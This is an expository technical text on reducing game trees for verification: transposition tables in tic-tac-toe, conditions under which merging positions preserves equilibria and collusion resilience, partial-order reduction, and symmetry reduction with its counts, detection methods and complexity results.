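In tic-tac-toe, players can reach the same board by placing their marks in different orders. After six moves, X and O have three marks each, so they could have reached the board in 3! × 3! = 36 ways. They can reach a full board without a winner in 5! × 4! = 2,880 ways, and the 16 such boards account for all 46,080 drawn games. Players can reach boards with a winner in fewer ways, because the winning mark must come last. The 255,168 possible games end on 958 different boards.

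The last three rows of the table hold 87% of the nodes but only 29% of the boards, so most of the tree's growth comes from repeated boards.

### Storing each position once

Game programmers call a position that players can reach by more than one order of moves a transposition. A transposition table stores the result for each position the first time the program works it out. With a table, backward induction for a zero-sum game looks like this:

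```
table = empty

value(position):
    if position is in table:   return table[position]
    if the game is over:       v = X's score
    else if X is to move:      v = largest value(next position) over all moves
    else:                      v = smallest value(next position) over all moves
    table[position] = v
    return v
```

With the table, the program effectively searches a graph instead of walking the whole tree. Each position is a single node in this graph, and several branches can lead into it. In tic-tac-toe the graph has no cycles, because every move adds a mark. Two short teaching programs by Mueller show how little the code has to change. *tic tac toe count tree* counts every node, and *tic tac toe count dag* adds a table lookup and a store to count every position once.

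The table keeps the program from searching below the same board twice, but the program can still arrive at that board more than once. Lomont's program makes 16,168 visits, one to the empty board and 16,167 for the moves available on all the boards where play continues. The board is new on 5,478 of these visits, and on the other 10,690 the program finds it in the table and turns back. The work therefore falls by a factor of 34 rather than 100. In Market Entry, where no two histories reach the same position, a table would save no work.

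Storing positions in a table takes more memory than walking the tree. A program that walks the tree needs to keep only the current line of play, which is at most ten boards in tic-tac-toe, while a table needs an entry for every position. Lomont reads the board as a nine-digit number in base 3, with 0 for an empty square, 1 for X and 2 for O. There are 3^9 = 19,683 such numbers, so an array with two bits for each would take about 5 kilobytes. In larger games, the table can fill a computer's memory long before the search runs out of time. The program can then discard entries without getting wrong answers, because it searches a position again if its entry is missing.

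A riskier way to save space is to store a short fingerprint of each position instead of the full position. In Zobrist hashing, a common method in chess programs, the programmer assigns a random string of bits to every combination of piece and square, and the program combines the strings for the pieces on the board. Two different positions can get the same fingerprint. With a billion positions and 64-bit fingerprints, the chance of at least one clash is about 3%. That risk is acceptable in a game-playing program, but a verifier meant to prove a result should store the full position, or a code like Lomont's that is different for every board. Combining a table with cut-offs can also cause errors.

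### When merging is safe

A program can safely treat two nodes as one position if the games below them are identical. It must be the same player's turn, the same moves must be available and lead to matching nodes, and the matching leaves must have the same payoffs.

A picture of the board doesn't always show whether two positions are the same. In chess, a king that has moved can't castle later, even if it has returned to its original square, so a chess program must include castling rights in the position. Rain and colleagues' routing game lets each player share the secret only once, so its positions must record who has already shared it as well as who knows it. Each extra detail separates positions that would otherwise be the same, so fewer can be merged.

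Payoffs can also depend on the past. If a player has paid a fee on one route but not on another, the payoffs at the leaves below the two nodes differ by that fee. The program can still merge the nodes if it stores only the gains and losses still to come and adds the past ones after looking up the result. This works because adding the same amount to every leaf doesn't change which leaf a player prefers.

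These conditions are enough in a zero-sum game, even when moves tie. A node's value depends only on the values of the nodes below it, so working up from the leaves gives identical subtrees identical values.

Weak immunity works in almost the same way. Whether a player can be sure to avoid a loss depends only on the game below the node, except on the honest history, where the strategy has to make the honest moves. If the same position occurs elsewhere in the tree, the player is free to move differently there. A verifier can therefore check the honest history node by node and use the table only for the branches that leave it. In tic-tac-toe, that means treating ten nodes separately.

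### How merging can lose an equilibrium

Practicality is harder to preserve, because a player who is indifferent between two moves can choose differently at two copies of the same position. Consider a game with three players, A, B and C, whose payoffs appear in that order:

```
A --- go ---> s: B --- left ---> (2, 0, 0)
 \                \
  \                right ---> (0, 0, 2)
   \
    pass ---> C --- stop ---> (1, 0, 1)
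               \
                go ---> s: B --- left ---> (2, 0, 0)
                            \
                             right ---> (0, 0, 2)
```

The position s occurs twice, and B gets 0 whatever happens. B has two decision nodes, so there are four cases:

| B's move if A went to s | B's move if C went to s | What C does | What A does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | stops | goes | (2, 0, 0) |
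| left | right | goes | goes | (2, 0, 0) |
| right | left | stops | passes | (1, 0, 1) |
| right | right | goes | either | (0, 0, 2) |

All four are subgame perfect. In the third, A and C both avoid s because each expects to get nothing there. Both can expect this only if B plays right when A has moved to s and left when C has. A program that merges the two copies of s and stores a single move for it would find only the first and last cases. If the honest history were "A passes, C stops", the program would wrongly report that it isn't practical.

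If the merged game has an equilibrium, the tree has one too, because the players can follow it by making the same move at every copy of a position. But the tree may have an equilibrium even if the merged game has none.

Letting B choose randomly doesn't always solve the problem. If B tosses a coin at s, A and C each expect 1 from going there, so they are willing to accept the sure (1, 0, 1). But if the sure payoff is (½, 0, ½) instead, A would pass only if B moved left at most a quarter of the time, and C would stop only if B moved left at least three quarters of the time. No single probability meets both conditions, although the original tree still has an equilibrium with this outcome.

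Economists call a subgame perfect equilibrium Markov perfect if each player's move depends only on the position and not on how play got there. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole developed the idea and used it to study firms that compete over many periods. The merged game keeps all of the tree's Markov perfect equilibria and no others. Leaving out the others can be reasonable when predicting behaviour, since they may rely on players treating identical situations differently for no material reason. But Brugger and colleagues' definition of practicality allows any subgame perfect equilibrium.

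A verifier can keep the table and still find all the outcomes by storing a set of payoffs for each position, as it would have to for the ultimatum game. In the example, s gets the set {(2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2)}. At C's node, C stops if it expects (2, 0, 0) from s and goes if it expects (0, 0, 2), so the set is {(1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2)}. At the root, A compares each payoff for s with each payoff for C's node, which gives {(2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2)}. The program uses the same stored set at both copies of s but can pick a different payoff at each.

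In general, a payoff attainable after one move is also attainable at the node above if every other move has at least one attainable payoff that is no better for the player choosing. The set of attainable payoffs at a node can't be larger than the number of different payoffs at the leaves below it, so these sets stay small in games with few possible results.

### Collusion resilience needs to know who deviated

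Merging can also go wrong for collusion resilience, even without ties. Suppose A can pass or go to a position t. If A passes, B can also pass or go to t. In the honest history, both pass and everyone gets 0. At t, C chooses between the payoffs (−1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −2).

C has to choose the first payoff if A went to t and the second if B did, so that whichever of them deviated loses. With this strategy, no group can gain. A and B each get −1 alone and 0 together, and neither can get a joint payoff above 0 by working with C. But if C must make the same move at both copies of t, one of A and B can gain 1 by deviating alone. Merging the copies therefore makes the game fail a check that the tree passes.

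Each table entry has to record the position and which players have departed from the strategy so far, because only groups that contain those players could have brought the game to that node. Merging is then safe again, but a position may need several entries, up to one for each coalition.

### Not generating the other orders at all

Even with a table, a program has to generate a position before it can check whether that position is a repeat. Partial-order reduction avoids some of this work by not trying every order of moves. Researchers developed it in the 1990s for checking concurrent programs, whose steps can interleave in many ways, like those of the bank's transfer and credit check.

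Two moves are independent if neither makes the other possible or impossible and both orders lead to the same position. Suppose ten processes each have one step to take, and all the steps are independent. The steps can be taken in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Merging identical positions leaves 2^10 = 1,024, one for each set of steps already taken. If the order doesn't matter to the property being checked, a program can follow just one order, which has 11 positions.

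Partial-order reduction doesn't help with tic-tac-toe, because it swaps neighbouring moves, and in tic-tac-toe those always belong to different players, who have to take turns. It is more useful for protocols, where several people may be able to act at the same time. Rain and colleagues fixed the order of moves in the routing game by hand. Partial-order reduction could in principle make such choices automatically if the right conditions hold.

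### What an opponent changes

Without an opponent, a program only has to find out whether some order of moves reaches a goal, so it can skip any order equivalent to one it keeps. Against an opponent, the positions along the way also matter, because the opponent may be able to act in one of them.

Bønneland, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Stubborn Set Reduction for Two-Player Reachability Games*, worked out conditions for games in which both players see everything, player 1 tries to reach a goal and player 2 tries to prevent it. In one of their examples, player 1 can start with move a or move c. Starting with a leads to a win, but playing c and then a gives player 2 a chance to act, and player 1 can no longer force a win.

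At each position, the program chooses a "stubborn set" of moves and explores only the available moves in that set. Two conditions are enough when there is no opponent:

- If some sequence of moves outside the set can come before a move in the set, the move in the set can also come first, with the same result.
- Every way of reaching the goal uses at least one move in the set.

The opponent makes several more necessary:

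- If both players can move, the program explores every available move.
- If only one player can move, moves outside the set can't by themselves give the other player a chance to act.
- The program explores either all of player 1's available moves or only "safe" ones. A safe move is one that player 1 can bring forward without giving player 2 an extra chance to act.
- If player 2 can move, the set includes at least one available move of player 2 that moves outside the set can't make impossible.
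- If player 2 could reach the goal with its own moves alone, the program explores all of player 2's available moves.

An earlier conference version left out the last condition, and its proof was wrong. Thomas Neele of Eindhoven University of Technology found a counterexample in which only player 2 has any moves. Playing a reaches the goal at once. Playing b and then a leads to a dead end without passing through the goal, so player 2 would start with b. But the old conditions allowed the program to explore only a and conclude that player 1 was certain to win. Playing a and then b ends in the same position as playing b and then a, so a check that compared only final positions would miss the difference.

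Checking the conditions exactly would take too long, since they refer to all possible sequences of moves. Bønneland and colleagues use a cautious approximation for Petri nets, which are models in which moves take tokens from some places and put them in others. If a move in the set isn't available because a place has too few tokens, the program adds every move that could put tokens there. If a move in the set is available, the program adds every move that takes tokens from any of the same places. It applies similar rules to moves that too many tokens would block. It repeats this until there are no more moves to add. The resulting set may be larger than necessary, which slows the search but doesn't make the result wrong.

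They built this into TAPAAL, a verification tool for Petri nets, and ran several kinds of game with and without the reduction, with a limit of 12 hours and 110 GB of memory. These are some of the larger instances:

| Game | Time without (s) | Time with (s) | Positions without | Positions with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuring a product with 60 features | 1,749 | 0.13 | 117,313,000 | 13,000 |
| Nim, up to 11 pebbles per turn | 326 | 3.3 | 59,491,000 | 1,167,000 |
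| Two trains at Lyngby station | 1,440 | 116 | 137,169,000 | 11,213,000 |
| Cars at intersections | 76 | 29 | 2,464,000 | 740,000 |
| Producers and consumers | 1,226 | 757 | 164,096,000 | 104,185,000 |
| Production line, keeping a resource available | 539 | 180 | 79,903,000 | 65,759,000 |
| Production line, avoiding deadlock | 247 | 238 | 36,569,000 | 35,918,000 |

The tool already stores each position only once, so these savings come on top of those from merging. They range from almost nothing to about 9,000 times fewer positions. In the product game with 20 features, the reduction cuts the number of positions from 4.3 million to about 4,000. Going from 20 to 60 features multiplies the full count by 27 and the reduced count by about three.

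In the first production-line game, the reduction cuts the time by two thirds, even though it cuts the number of positions by only 18%. Bønneland and colleagues explain that it also cuts the number of routes by which the search reaches each position, so there are fewer repeat visits. In tic-tac-toe, repeat visits made up 10,690 of the 16,168 visits.

The results include only games that the tool could solve both with and without the reduction, so they leave out any that needed it. They also cover only questions of whether player 1 can force the game to reach a goal. Weak immunity could be put in this form, since it requires that each player can force the game to reach a leaf with a payoff of at least 0 for them, whatever the others do. Practicality couldn't, because it depends on several players' preferences.

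### Players who see only part of the game

In *Towards Partial Order Reductions for Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues (2020) studied games in which each player, or agent, sees only its own state. They used a version of alternating-time temporal logic, which can express claims such as "these agents have a strategy that keeps two trains from ever being in the tunnel together, whatever the others do". The agents' strategies have no memory, so each agent's choice depends only on its current state.

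They call an event invisible if it involves nobody in the group whose abilities are in question and changes none of the facts that the claim mentions. Two events are independent if no agent takes part in both and at least one of them is invisible. At each state, the search can explore just some of the possible events under these conditions:

- No event that depends on one of the chosen events can happen before a chosen event does.
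- If the search leaves anything out, all the chosen events are invisible.
- Every cycle in the reduced model contains a state where the search explores everything. Otherwise it could put off an event forever.

These are essentially the same conditions that checkers already used for claims about single runs of a system, with no strategies involved. Jamroga and colleagues could therefore use the existing checker Spin to produce the reduced models. In the train example, the full model grows exponentially with the number of trains and the reduced one only linearly. For a pipeline of processes, the reduction removes more than 90% of the states in the larger instances. In a voting model with seven voters and a coercer, it removes 62% of the states and up to 70% of the transitions. The claim being checked there is that a voter can vote for one candidate and show the coercer a receipt for another.

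The method works because swapping two independent events doesn't change what any member of the group observes, so it doesn't change what they do. This no longer holds with perfect information. Suppose agent 1 can do a and agent 2 can do b, and agent 1's strategy is to do a only if b hasn't happened yet. That strategy allows a before b but not b before a, although the two events are independent. Jamroga and colleagues conclude that their reduction doesn't work for perfect information, which is the setting of Market Entry and CheckMate's models. Bønneland and colleagues do handle perfect information, but only with the extra conditions.

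Some of the same researchers later found that the 2020 model could misjudge what agents could achieve, and they repaired it without losing the reduction. *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall* (Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024, last revised in October 2025) extends the result to agents who remember everything they have observed. This matters for security, where a checker shouldn't assume that an attacker is forgetful. The proof requires that an agent's strategy doesn't change when nothing happens from its point of view. An agent with a clock could break this rule by noticing how long the others had taken. The paper has no experiments. General model checking for such agents is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case, and the reduction doesn't change that.

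### When two trees are the same game

Game theorists had asked a related question much earlier. In 1952, F. B. Thompson proved that two finite games have the same reduced normal form exactly when one can turn into the other through four simple transformations. The reduced normal form is a table of the payoffs for every combination of strategies, in which strategies that always give the same payoffs count as one. RAND's *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, the publisher's listing for Thompson's paper, also mentions using the transformations to simplify games. They are:

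- Interchange: if one player moves right after another without seeing the other's move, the two can swap places.
- Coalescing: two decisions in a row by the same player become one decision.
- Adding a superfluous move: a player gets a choice that makes no difference, and nobody learns what the player chose.
- Inflation and deflation: a player gains or loses information that the player could work out by remembering an earlier move of their own.

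Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argue that the last of these changes a game strategically, because it can produce games in which players forget what they did. They show that the other three, one of them modified, are enough for games in which players remember everything.

Most of these transformations do little to shrink a tree. Suppose a player chooses between x and y, and after y chooses between a and b. Coalescing turns the two choices into a single one between x, a and b, which reduces the tree from five nodes to four but keeps all three leaves. Removing a superfluous move can shrink the tree more, because it deletes a copy of everything that follows.

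But even adding or removing a superfluous move can change a verifier's result. Suppose that in Market Entry, E chooses between sharing and fighting without knowing whether M entered. If M stayed out, E's choice has no effect, so the table of payoffs is the same as before. But the decision after entry is no longer a subgame, because E can't tell whether M entered. E's threat to fight therefore no longer has to be credible, and staying out becomes practical. Weak immunity and collusion resilience don't change, because they depend only on the payoffs of joint strategies, as long as the verifier accepts either of E's moves as honest when M stays out.

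*Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) uses a stricter notion of sameness that rules out this case. It compares which end of the game each combination of plans leads to, not just the payoffs. Two games are the same in this sense exactly when interchange and coalescing, or their reverses, can turn one into the other.

Interchange is the closest of Thompson's transformations to partial-order reduction, and it has the same limitation that Jamroga and colleagues found. It only works if the second player can't see the first player's move, so in a game with perfect information it can never swap moves by two different players.

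## How much can symmetry remove, and when is it safe?

Merging identical positions leaves tic-tac-toe with 5,478 boards, but many of these are rotations or reflections of one another. For example, rotating a board with a single X in the top left corner by 180 degrees gives the board with a single X in the bottom right corner. A program that recognises this has to solve only one of the two.

### The eight symmetries of the board

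A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its squares, moves or players that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In tic-tac-toe, a relabelling of the nine squares is a symmetry if it turns every winning line into a winning line. Numbering the squares helps to find them all:

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
7 8 9
```

The centre lies on four lines, each corner on three and each edge square on two, so a symmetry has to keep 5 in place and send corners to corners. Square 1 can go to any of the four corners. Square 9 must then go to the opposite corner, because 1, 5 and 9 form a line. Square 3 can go to either of the two remaining corners, 7 takes the other, and the side lines determine where the edge squares go. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 possibilities, which are four rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and four reflections.

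Doing any two of these eight symmetries in a row gives one of the eight, and each has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. The orbit of a square, a board or a history is the set of everything the symmetries turn it into. The nine squares have three orbits (the corners, the edge squares and the centre), so X's nine possible first moves reduce to three.

### Why eight symmetries save at most a factor of eight

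Applying all the symmetries in a group of size g to a board produces the board's orbit, so an orbit has at most g members. N boards must therefore form at least N/g orbits, and the same bound holds for histories or anything else the symmetries act on. No program can use the eight symmetries of the tic-tac-toe board to shrink a count by more than a factor of eight.

An orbit can have fewer than g members. If k of the g symmetries leave a board unchanged, its orbit has g/k members. A board with a single X in a corner is unchanged by the identity and one diagonal reflection, so its orbit has 8/2 = 4 members, one for each corner.

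This gives an exact way to count orbits, known as Burnside's lemma. The number of orbits equals the number of items each symmetry leaves unchanged, summed over all symmetries and divided by g. This works because an orbit with g/k members adds k to the sum for each member, so every orbit adds g in total.

A history stays unchanged only if every move in it stays on its square. For the tic-tac-toe tree, the counts are:

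- The identity leaves all 549,946 histories unchanged.
- Each of the three other rotations moves every square except the centre. Only two histories survive, the empty one and the one in which X has just taken the centre.
- Each of the four reflections keeps three squares in place. The histories that use only those squares number 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16.

The number of histories up to symmetry is therefore

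(549,946 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 16) / 8 = 68,752.

Symmetry can't reduce the tree below 68,744 nodes, and it gets within eight nodes of that limit because every orbit of histories has exactly eight members from the fourth move on.

Boards can be symmetric in more ways, because it doesn't matter which of two X's came first. The seven non-trivial symmetries leave a total of 642 boards unchanged, counting a board once for each symmetry that preserves it. That makes (5,478 + 642)/8 = 765 boards up to symmetry, which is also the number that Lomont found by running a program. The same method works for each stage of the game:

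| Moves played | Nodes up to symmetry | Different boards | Boards up to symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 72 | 12 |
| 3 | 66 | 252 | 38 |
| 4 | 378 | 756 | 108 |
| 5 | 1,890 | 1,260 | 174 |
| 6 | 6,840 | 1,520 | 204 |
| 7 | 18,522 | 1,140 | 153 |
| 8 | 25,056 | 390 | 57 |
| 9 | 15,984 | 78 | 15 |
| Total | 68,752 | 5,478 | 765 |

Merging identical positions shrinks the tree here by a factor of 100, while symmetry alone shrinks it by a factor of only 8. Using both shrinks it by a factor of 719, so symmetry reduces the merged tree by a further factor of 7.2. Merging's advantage would grow on a larger square board, which still has only eight rotations and reflections but lets players reach a position in more orders.

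### Looking positions up by their canonical form

A program can combine the two methods by changing one step of the table lookup. Before it looks up a position, it replaces the position by a canonical form, one agreed representative of the orbit:

```
table = empty

value(position):
    c = smallest code among all symmetric versions of position
    if c is in table:          return table[c]
    work out v as before
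    table[c] = v
    return v
```

Lomont's program already encodes each board as a base-3 number, so it can compute the numbers for all eight rotations and reflections of a board and keep the smallest. A lone X in a corner has the code 1, 9, 729 or 6,561, depending on the corner, so the canonical version is the one with the X in the top left, whose code is 1.

With this change, the program makes 2,271 visits instead of 16,168, but each visit now requires eight codes. That makes 18,168 codes in total, slightly more than before. The saving comes from storing, and generating moves for, about a seventh as many boards. In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, where making a move takes barely longer than rotating a board, the running time may fall by much less than the number of visits.

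If the table also stores the best move, the program has to remember which symmetry it used and undo it before playing. A stored "take the top left corner" may mean the bottom right corner on the actual board. If a position matches a stored one only after players A and B trade places, the program also has to swap their payoffs, so that A gets the payoff stored for B.

Schiffel's *Symmetry Detection in General Game Playing* (2010) measured when checking for symmetry is worth the extra computation. In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without further help. Before exploring a new position, Schiffel's program checks whether any symmetric version of it is already in its table. Expanding a position means working out the moves and the positions they lead to. In 13 games, computing the symmetric versions took between 0.02 and 3 times as long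 as expanding the position.

The time saved is the number of positions skipped times the time to expand one, minus the number of positions expanded times the time to compute one position's symmetric versions. If symmetry reduces the number of positions by a factor of r, the method therefore saves time when computing a position's symmetric versions takes less than r − 1 times as long as expanding it. In tic-tac-toe, Schiffel's program avoided about seven eighths of the positions, and the reduction is 86% by Lomont's exact counts.

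Symmetry reduction slowed the search in some games. One consisted of two copies of the same game played in parallel and had a great many symmetries, which took a long time to apply. Schiffel notes that splitting it into its two halves would work much better. In another, a knight-moving puzzle, the rules were so simple that expanding a position took almost no time, and many of the symmetric positions lay deeper than the program searched. The program therefore estimates its saving as it runs and switches symmetry reduction off if the estimated loss passes a set limit.

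Skipping only equivalent moves at each node, such as three of the four corner replies after X takes the centre, takes less computation. It removes fewer positions, because lines of play that aren't symmetric to each other can also lead to equivalent boards. If X takes 1, O takes 2 and X takes 9, the board is the same as after 9, 2, 1, but no symmetry turns one sequence into the other. In most of Schiffel's games, looking up every symmetric position worked better than skipping equivalent moves, partly because finding the equivalent moves takes nearly as much work.

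### Interchangeable players

Tic-tac-toe has few symmetries, but a protocol with many users in the same role can have far more. If n players are interchangeable, each of the n! ways of renaming them is a symmetry, which gives 120 symmetries for five players and 3,628,800 for ten.

Symmetry among n players reduces the number of positions by a factor close to n! only if the players are usually in different situations. If a position records only which of k situations each player is in, there are k^n positions. Up to symmetry, only the number of players in each situation matters, which leaves (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!) positions. Five players who can each hold any of 100 balances have 10 billion positions, which symmetry reduces to 91,962,520, a factor of 109 out of a possible 120. Five players who have each either paid or not paid have 32 positions, which symmetry reduces to 6. The ten independent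 processes of the previous section have 1,024 positions, but only 11 if the processes are interchangeable, one for each possible total number of steps taken. That factor of 93 is far below 10!, but it keeps growing with the number of processes.

Symmetry could also reduce the number of coalitions to check for collusion resilience. Ten players form 1,022 coalitions, but if all ten are interchangeable and the strategy under test treats them alike, checking one coalition of each size from one to nine is enough.

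Extensive-form games limit this kind of saving, however. A symmetry of a game tree keeps the root in place, and the root belongs to one player, so no symmetry can swap that player with another. If the players move in a fixed order, the same argument applies at every level, and no symmetry of the whole tree can swap any two players. Parts of the tree can still match. Suppose A decides whether to pay, then B does, and then C moves. If the payoffs treat A and B alike, the subgame in which only A has paid is the same as the one in which only B has paid, with A and B renamed. A program can solve one and swap A's and B's payoffs to get the other.

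Many protocols also give their users different roles. In the Lightning routing game, each intermediary has a different deadline, and the order of the deadlines determines who could cut out whom. The four players in its 144-million-node tree are therefore not interchangeable, so symmetry can't shrink the tree by the factor of up to 24 (4!) that four interchangeable players would allow. Voters or bidders are better candidates for symmetry reduction, provided the rules don't favour whoever acts first.

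### Recognising an orbit can be hard

A program can try every symmetry when there are only eight, but ten interchangeable players can be renamed in 3.6 million ways. That is too many to try at every position, so the program needs a shortcut.

If one number describes each player's situation, sorting the numbers gives the canonical form. *State Space Analysis using Symmetries on Decision Diagrams* (Colange, Kordon and colleagues, 2012) uses this method for systems in general, not specifically for games. It defines the canonical form as the smallest version in dictionary order. If a list isn't sorted, some neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair gives a smaller list. Repeating this produces the sorted list, in at most 45 swaps for ten players.

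Whether the trick works depends on the symmetry group. If the only symmetries are rotations of a ring of three players, the list (1, 2, 0) has the canonical form (0, 1, 2). Rotating it one step left gives (2, 0, 1), which is larger, so a program that tried only single left steps and accepted only smaller lists would stop at (1, 2, 0). It has to try every rotation, which takes little computation because a ring of n players has only n rotations.

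It is harder to tell whether two positions are symmetric when they record relations between players, such as who shares a channel with whom. If the players are interchangeable, such a position is a graph with a vertex for each player and an edge for each channel. Two positions are in the same orbit exactly when some renaming of the vertices turns one graph into the other. Deciding this is the graph isomorphism problem, whose complexity is unsettled. The general version, called the orbit problem, is to decide whether two states belong to the same orbit of a given group, and it is at least as hard.

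*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism was known. Most researchers expected the problem to be neither solvable in polynomial time nor among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The best algorithm known at the time, published by László Babai in 2016, takes time exp((log n)^c) on graphs with n vertices, for some constant c. That grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n.

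A program doesn't have to recognise every pair of equivalent positions. If it misses a pair, it stores both positions and does some unnecessary work, but its answer is still correct. Colange and colleagues accept this when clients and servers are separately interchangeable but appear in the same records. In that case, their swaps don't always reach a single canonical form, so some orbits keep several representatives.

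They compared their program with one that used no symmetry. Both programs stored sets of states as decision diagrams, shared graphs that can represent billions of states compactly. Each run was limited to one hour and 5 GB of memory.

| System | States without symmetry | States with symmetry | Time without (s) | Time with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 clients and 8 servers | 2,130,740,721 | 2,295 | 306 | 19 |
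| Shop, size 15 | 207,629,747,172 | 1,186 | 692 | 12.5 |
| Product line, size 160 | about 4.7 × 10^49 | 966 | 844 | 2,472 |

With 8 clients and 8 servers, symmetry reduction cut the number of states by a factor of about 930,000. The largest possible factor is 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, because the clients can be reordered in 8! ways and so can the servers. With 12 clients and 12 servers, only the program that used symmetry finished.

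Reducing the number of states doesn't always make a program faster. In the product line, symmetry reduction left only 966 states but made the program almost three times as slow. The parts of the system didn't interact directly, so decision diagrams already stored the unreduced set efficiently, and the program spent its time computing canonical forms it didn't need.

### Finding the symmetries

In the methods described so far, the program's author has to supply the symmetries. An experienced person can often see them, such as rotations of a board or swaps of identical users, but a mistake could make a verifier's answer wrong. Schiffel's program finds symmetries in the game's rules.

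The rules are written in the Game Description Language as logical statements about which moves are legal, what they change and who wins. In tic-tac-toe, they refer to squares such as (a, 1) and (c, 3). If swapping a and c everywhere leaves the rules unchanged, the swap is a symmetry, in this case a reflection. A quarter turn also exchanges the two coordinates, so a column becomes a row. An earlier method by Gregory Kuhlmann and Peter Stone represented rules as graphs too, but couldn't express that exchange.

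Schiffel turns the rules into a graph with a vertex for each symbol, each rule, each part of a rule and each argument position, such as "first coordinate of a square". Edges connect the parts that belong together, and labels mark the different kinds of vertex. The standard program nauty then looks for automorphisms, which are ways of relabelling the vertices that preserve all edges and labels. This took at most a few seconds, even for large games. Schiffel proves that every automorphism corresponds to a real symmetry, so the method can't merge positions that aren't equivalent.

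The program can miss symmetries, though. In Schiffel's example, adding a rule that mentions only a, and whose condition is never true, leaves the game unchanged. But a and c no longer look alike in the graph, so the program doesn't find the reflection. Writing f(a) instead of a has a similar effect. These failures are safe for a verifier, since they make it slower without changing the result.

In *Constraint-Based Symmetry Detection in General Game Playing*, Koriche, Lagrue and colleagues (2017) try to make symmetry detection depend less on how the rules are written. They translate each turn into a constraint problem, with variables for the state, the players' moves and their scores. They then build a structure whose nodes each pair a variable with a value, and whose links join combinations that the constraints forbid. Rules that forbid the same combinations produce the same links, even if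 they are written differently. Nauty then looks for automorphisms of this structure rather than of the rules themselves.

This lets them look for a broader kind of symmetry. A structural symmetry preserves the rules and payoffs, while a minimax symmetry only has to preserve the value of each position under best play. Every structural symmetry is also a minimax symmetry, but the reverse isn't true.

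Koriche and colleagues tested their player on 25 games in 66,000 matches, with 15 seconds per move. Against the same player without symmetry detection, it won between 53% and 95% of the matches, depending on the game. It also beat two players that found symmetries using rule graphs, in all 25 games. Those two players also used different search methods, so the results don't isolate the effect of how each player found symmetries.

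Structural symmetries suit verification better than symmetries based on values. A program under time pressure can use symmetries that hold only for estimated values to play better, as Koriche and colleagues' player does, but a verifier can't prove anything with them. Exact minimax symmetries would be sound for values, but finding them requires already knowing the values. Minimax symmetries also ignore everything that follows a bad move except the value of the resulting position, so they may not preserve other properties, such as which histories a subgame perfect equilibrium can produce.

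### What is known about games written as tables

Tewolde and colleagues asked how hard it is, in principle, to find a game's symmetries. All their results concern normal-form games, in which each player chooses one action without seeing the others' choices and a table lists the payoffs for every combination of actions.

A symmetry of such a game relabels players and actions together. It must send all of one player's actions to a single player, and the player who takes player i's place must get the same payoff from the relabelled combination as player i got from the original. With N players who have m_1, ..., m_N actions, there are at most N! × m_1! × ... × m_N! symmetries. In Matching Pennies, where one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, the limit is 2! × 2! × 2! = 8, but only four of these relabellings are symmetries. If one player chooses "up" or "down"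 and the other chooses "left" or "right", one symmetry sends "up" to "left", "left" to "down", "down" to "right" and "right" back to "up", so it swaps the players and also flips one player's coin.

Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a game has any non-trivial symmetry is exactly as hard as deciding whether a graph has a non-trivial automorphism. Finding a complete description of the symmetries is as hard as graph isomorphism. Both results hold even for two-player zero-sum games, and the difficulty comes from players having many actions. If the number of actions per player stays below a fixed limit, a program can find all the symmetries in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Polynomial time is also enough, without that limit, to find only the symmetries that swap players and keep the actions' labels, or only those that relabel one player's actions.

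The second half of the paper is about equilibria that respect symmetries, meaning that players give equivalent actions equal probability. John Nash proved in 1951 that at least one always exists if players can choose at random. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding one is no harder in general than finding any equilibrium, though neither problem has a known efficient algorithm. The difficulty changes in special cases:

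- In two-player zero-sum games, a program can find an equilibrium that respects every symmetry in polynomial time, without first finding the symmetries.
- If the actions fall into a fixed number of orbits, polynomial time is also enough.
- In games where everyone gets the same payoff, finding some equilibrium is easy, since the largest entry in the table is one. Insisting on symmetry makes it as hard as a class of problems that people solve by gradient descent.

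Respecting symmetries can also lead to worse outcomes. In one example, two players get 10 points each if both pick red, 12 each if both pick yellow, both pick blue or both pick green, and nothing if they pick different colours. Yellow, blue and green are interchangeable, so strategies that respect the symmetry must give them equal probability. If both players choose at random among the three, they earn 4 points each on average, so red is the best symmetric choice. But both picking yellow is also an equilibrium, and it earns them 12 points each.

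These hardness results have little bearing on a game tree that is already written out. Converting tic-tac-toe to a table would require an entry for each of its roughly 10^64,548 joint strategies, but finding repeated subgames in the tree itself is easy. In one pass up from the leaves, a program can label each leaf with its payoffs and each inner node with its player and the sorted list of its children's labels. Two nodes get the same label exactly when their subgames are identical apart from the names of the moves. Matching subgames in which players have traded places takes more work. But the program must generate the whole tree first, whereas a symmetry known from the rules lets it avoid generating most of the tree.

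### A proof that the smaller game gives the same answer

Model checkers, programs that test whether a system satisfies a logical claim, have used symmetry since the 1990s. The original arguments dealt with single runs of a system. When there is an opponent, the reduction is safe only if a player can win the reduced game exactly when the player can win the original.

Markey and Vester (2014), in *Symmetry Reduction in Infinite Games with Finite Branching*, proved this for games in which two players take turns and see everything. Play may go on forever, but each state offers finitely many moves. The reduced game, which they call the quotient, has one state for each orbit. It has a move from one orbit to another if the original game has a move from some state in the first to some state in the second. Their symmetries relabel states and never swap the players.

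The theorem requires the symmetries to preserve the objective. If one infinite line of play counts as a win, any other line that visits equivalent states at each step must also count as a win. Then a player can win from a state in the original game exactly when the player can win from its orbit in the quotient. Vester (2016) gives a detailed proof in *Game-based verification and synthesis*.

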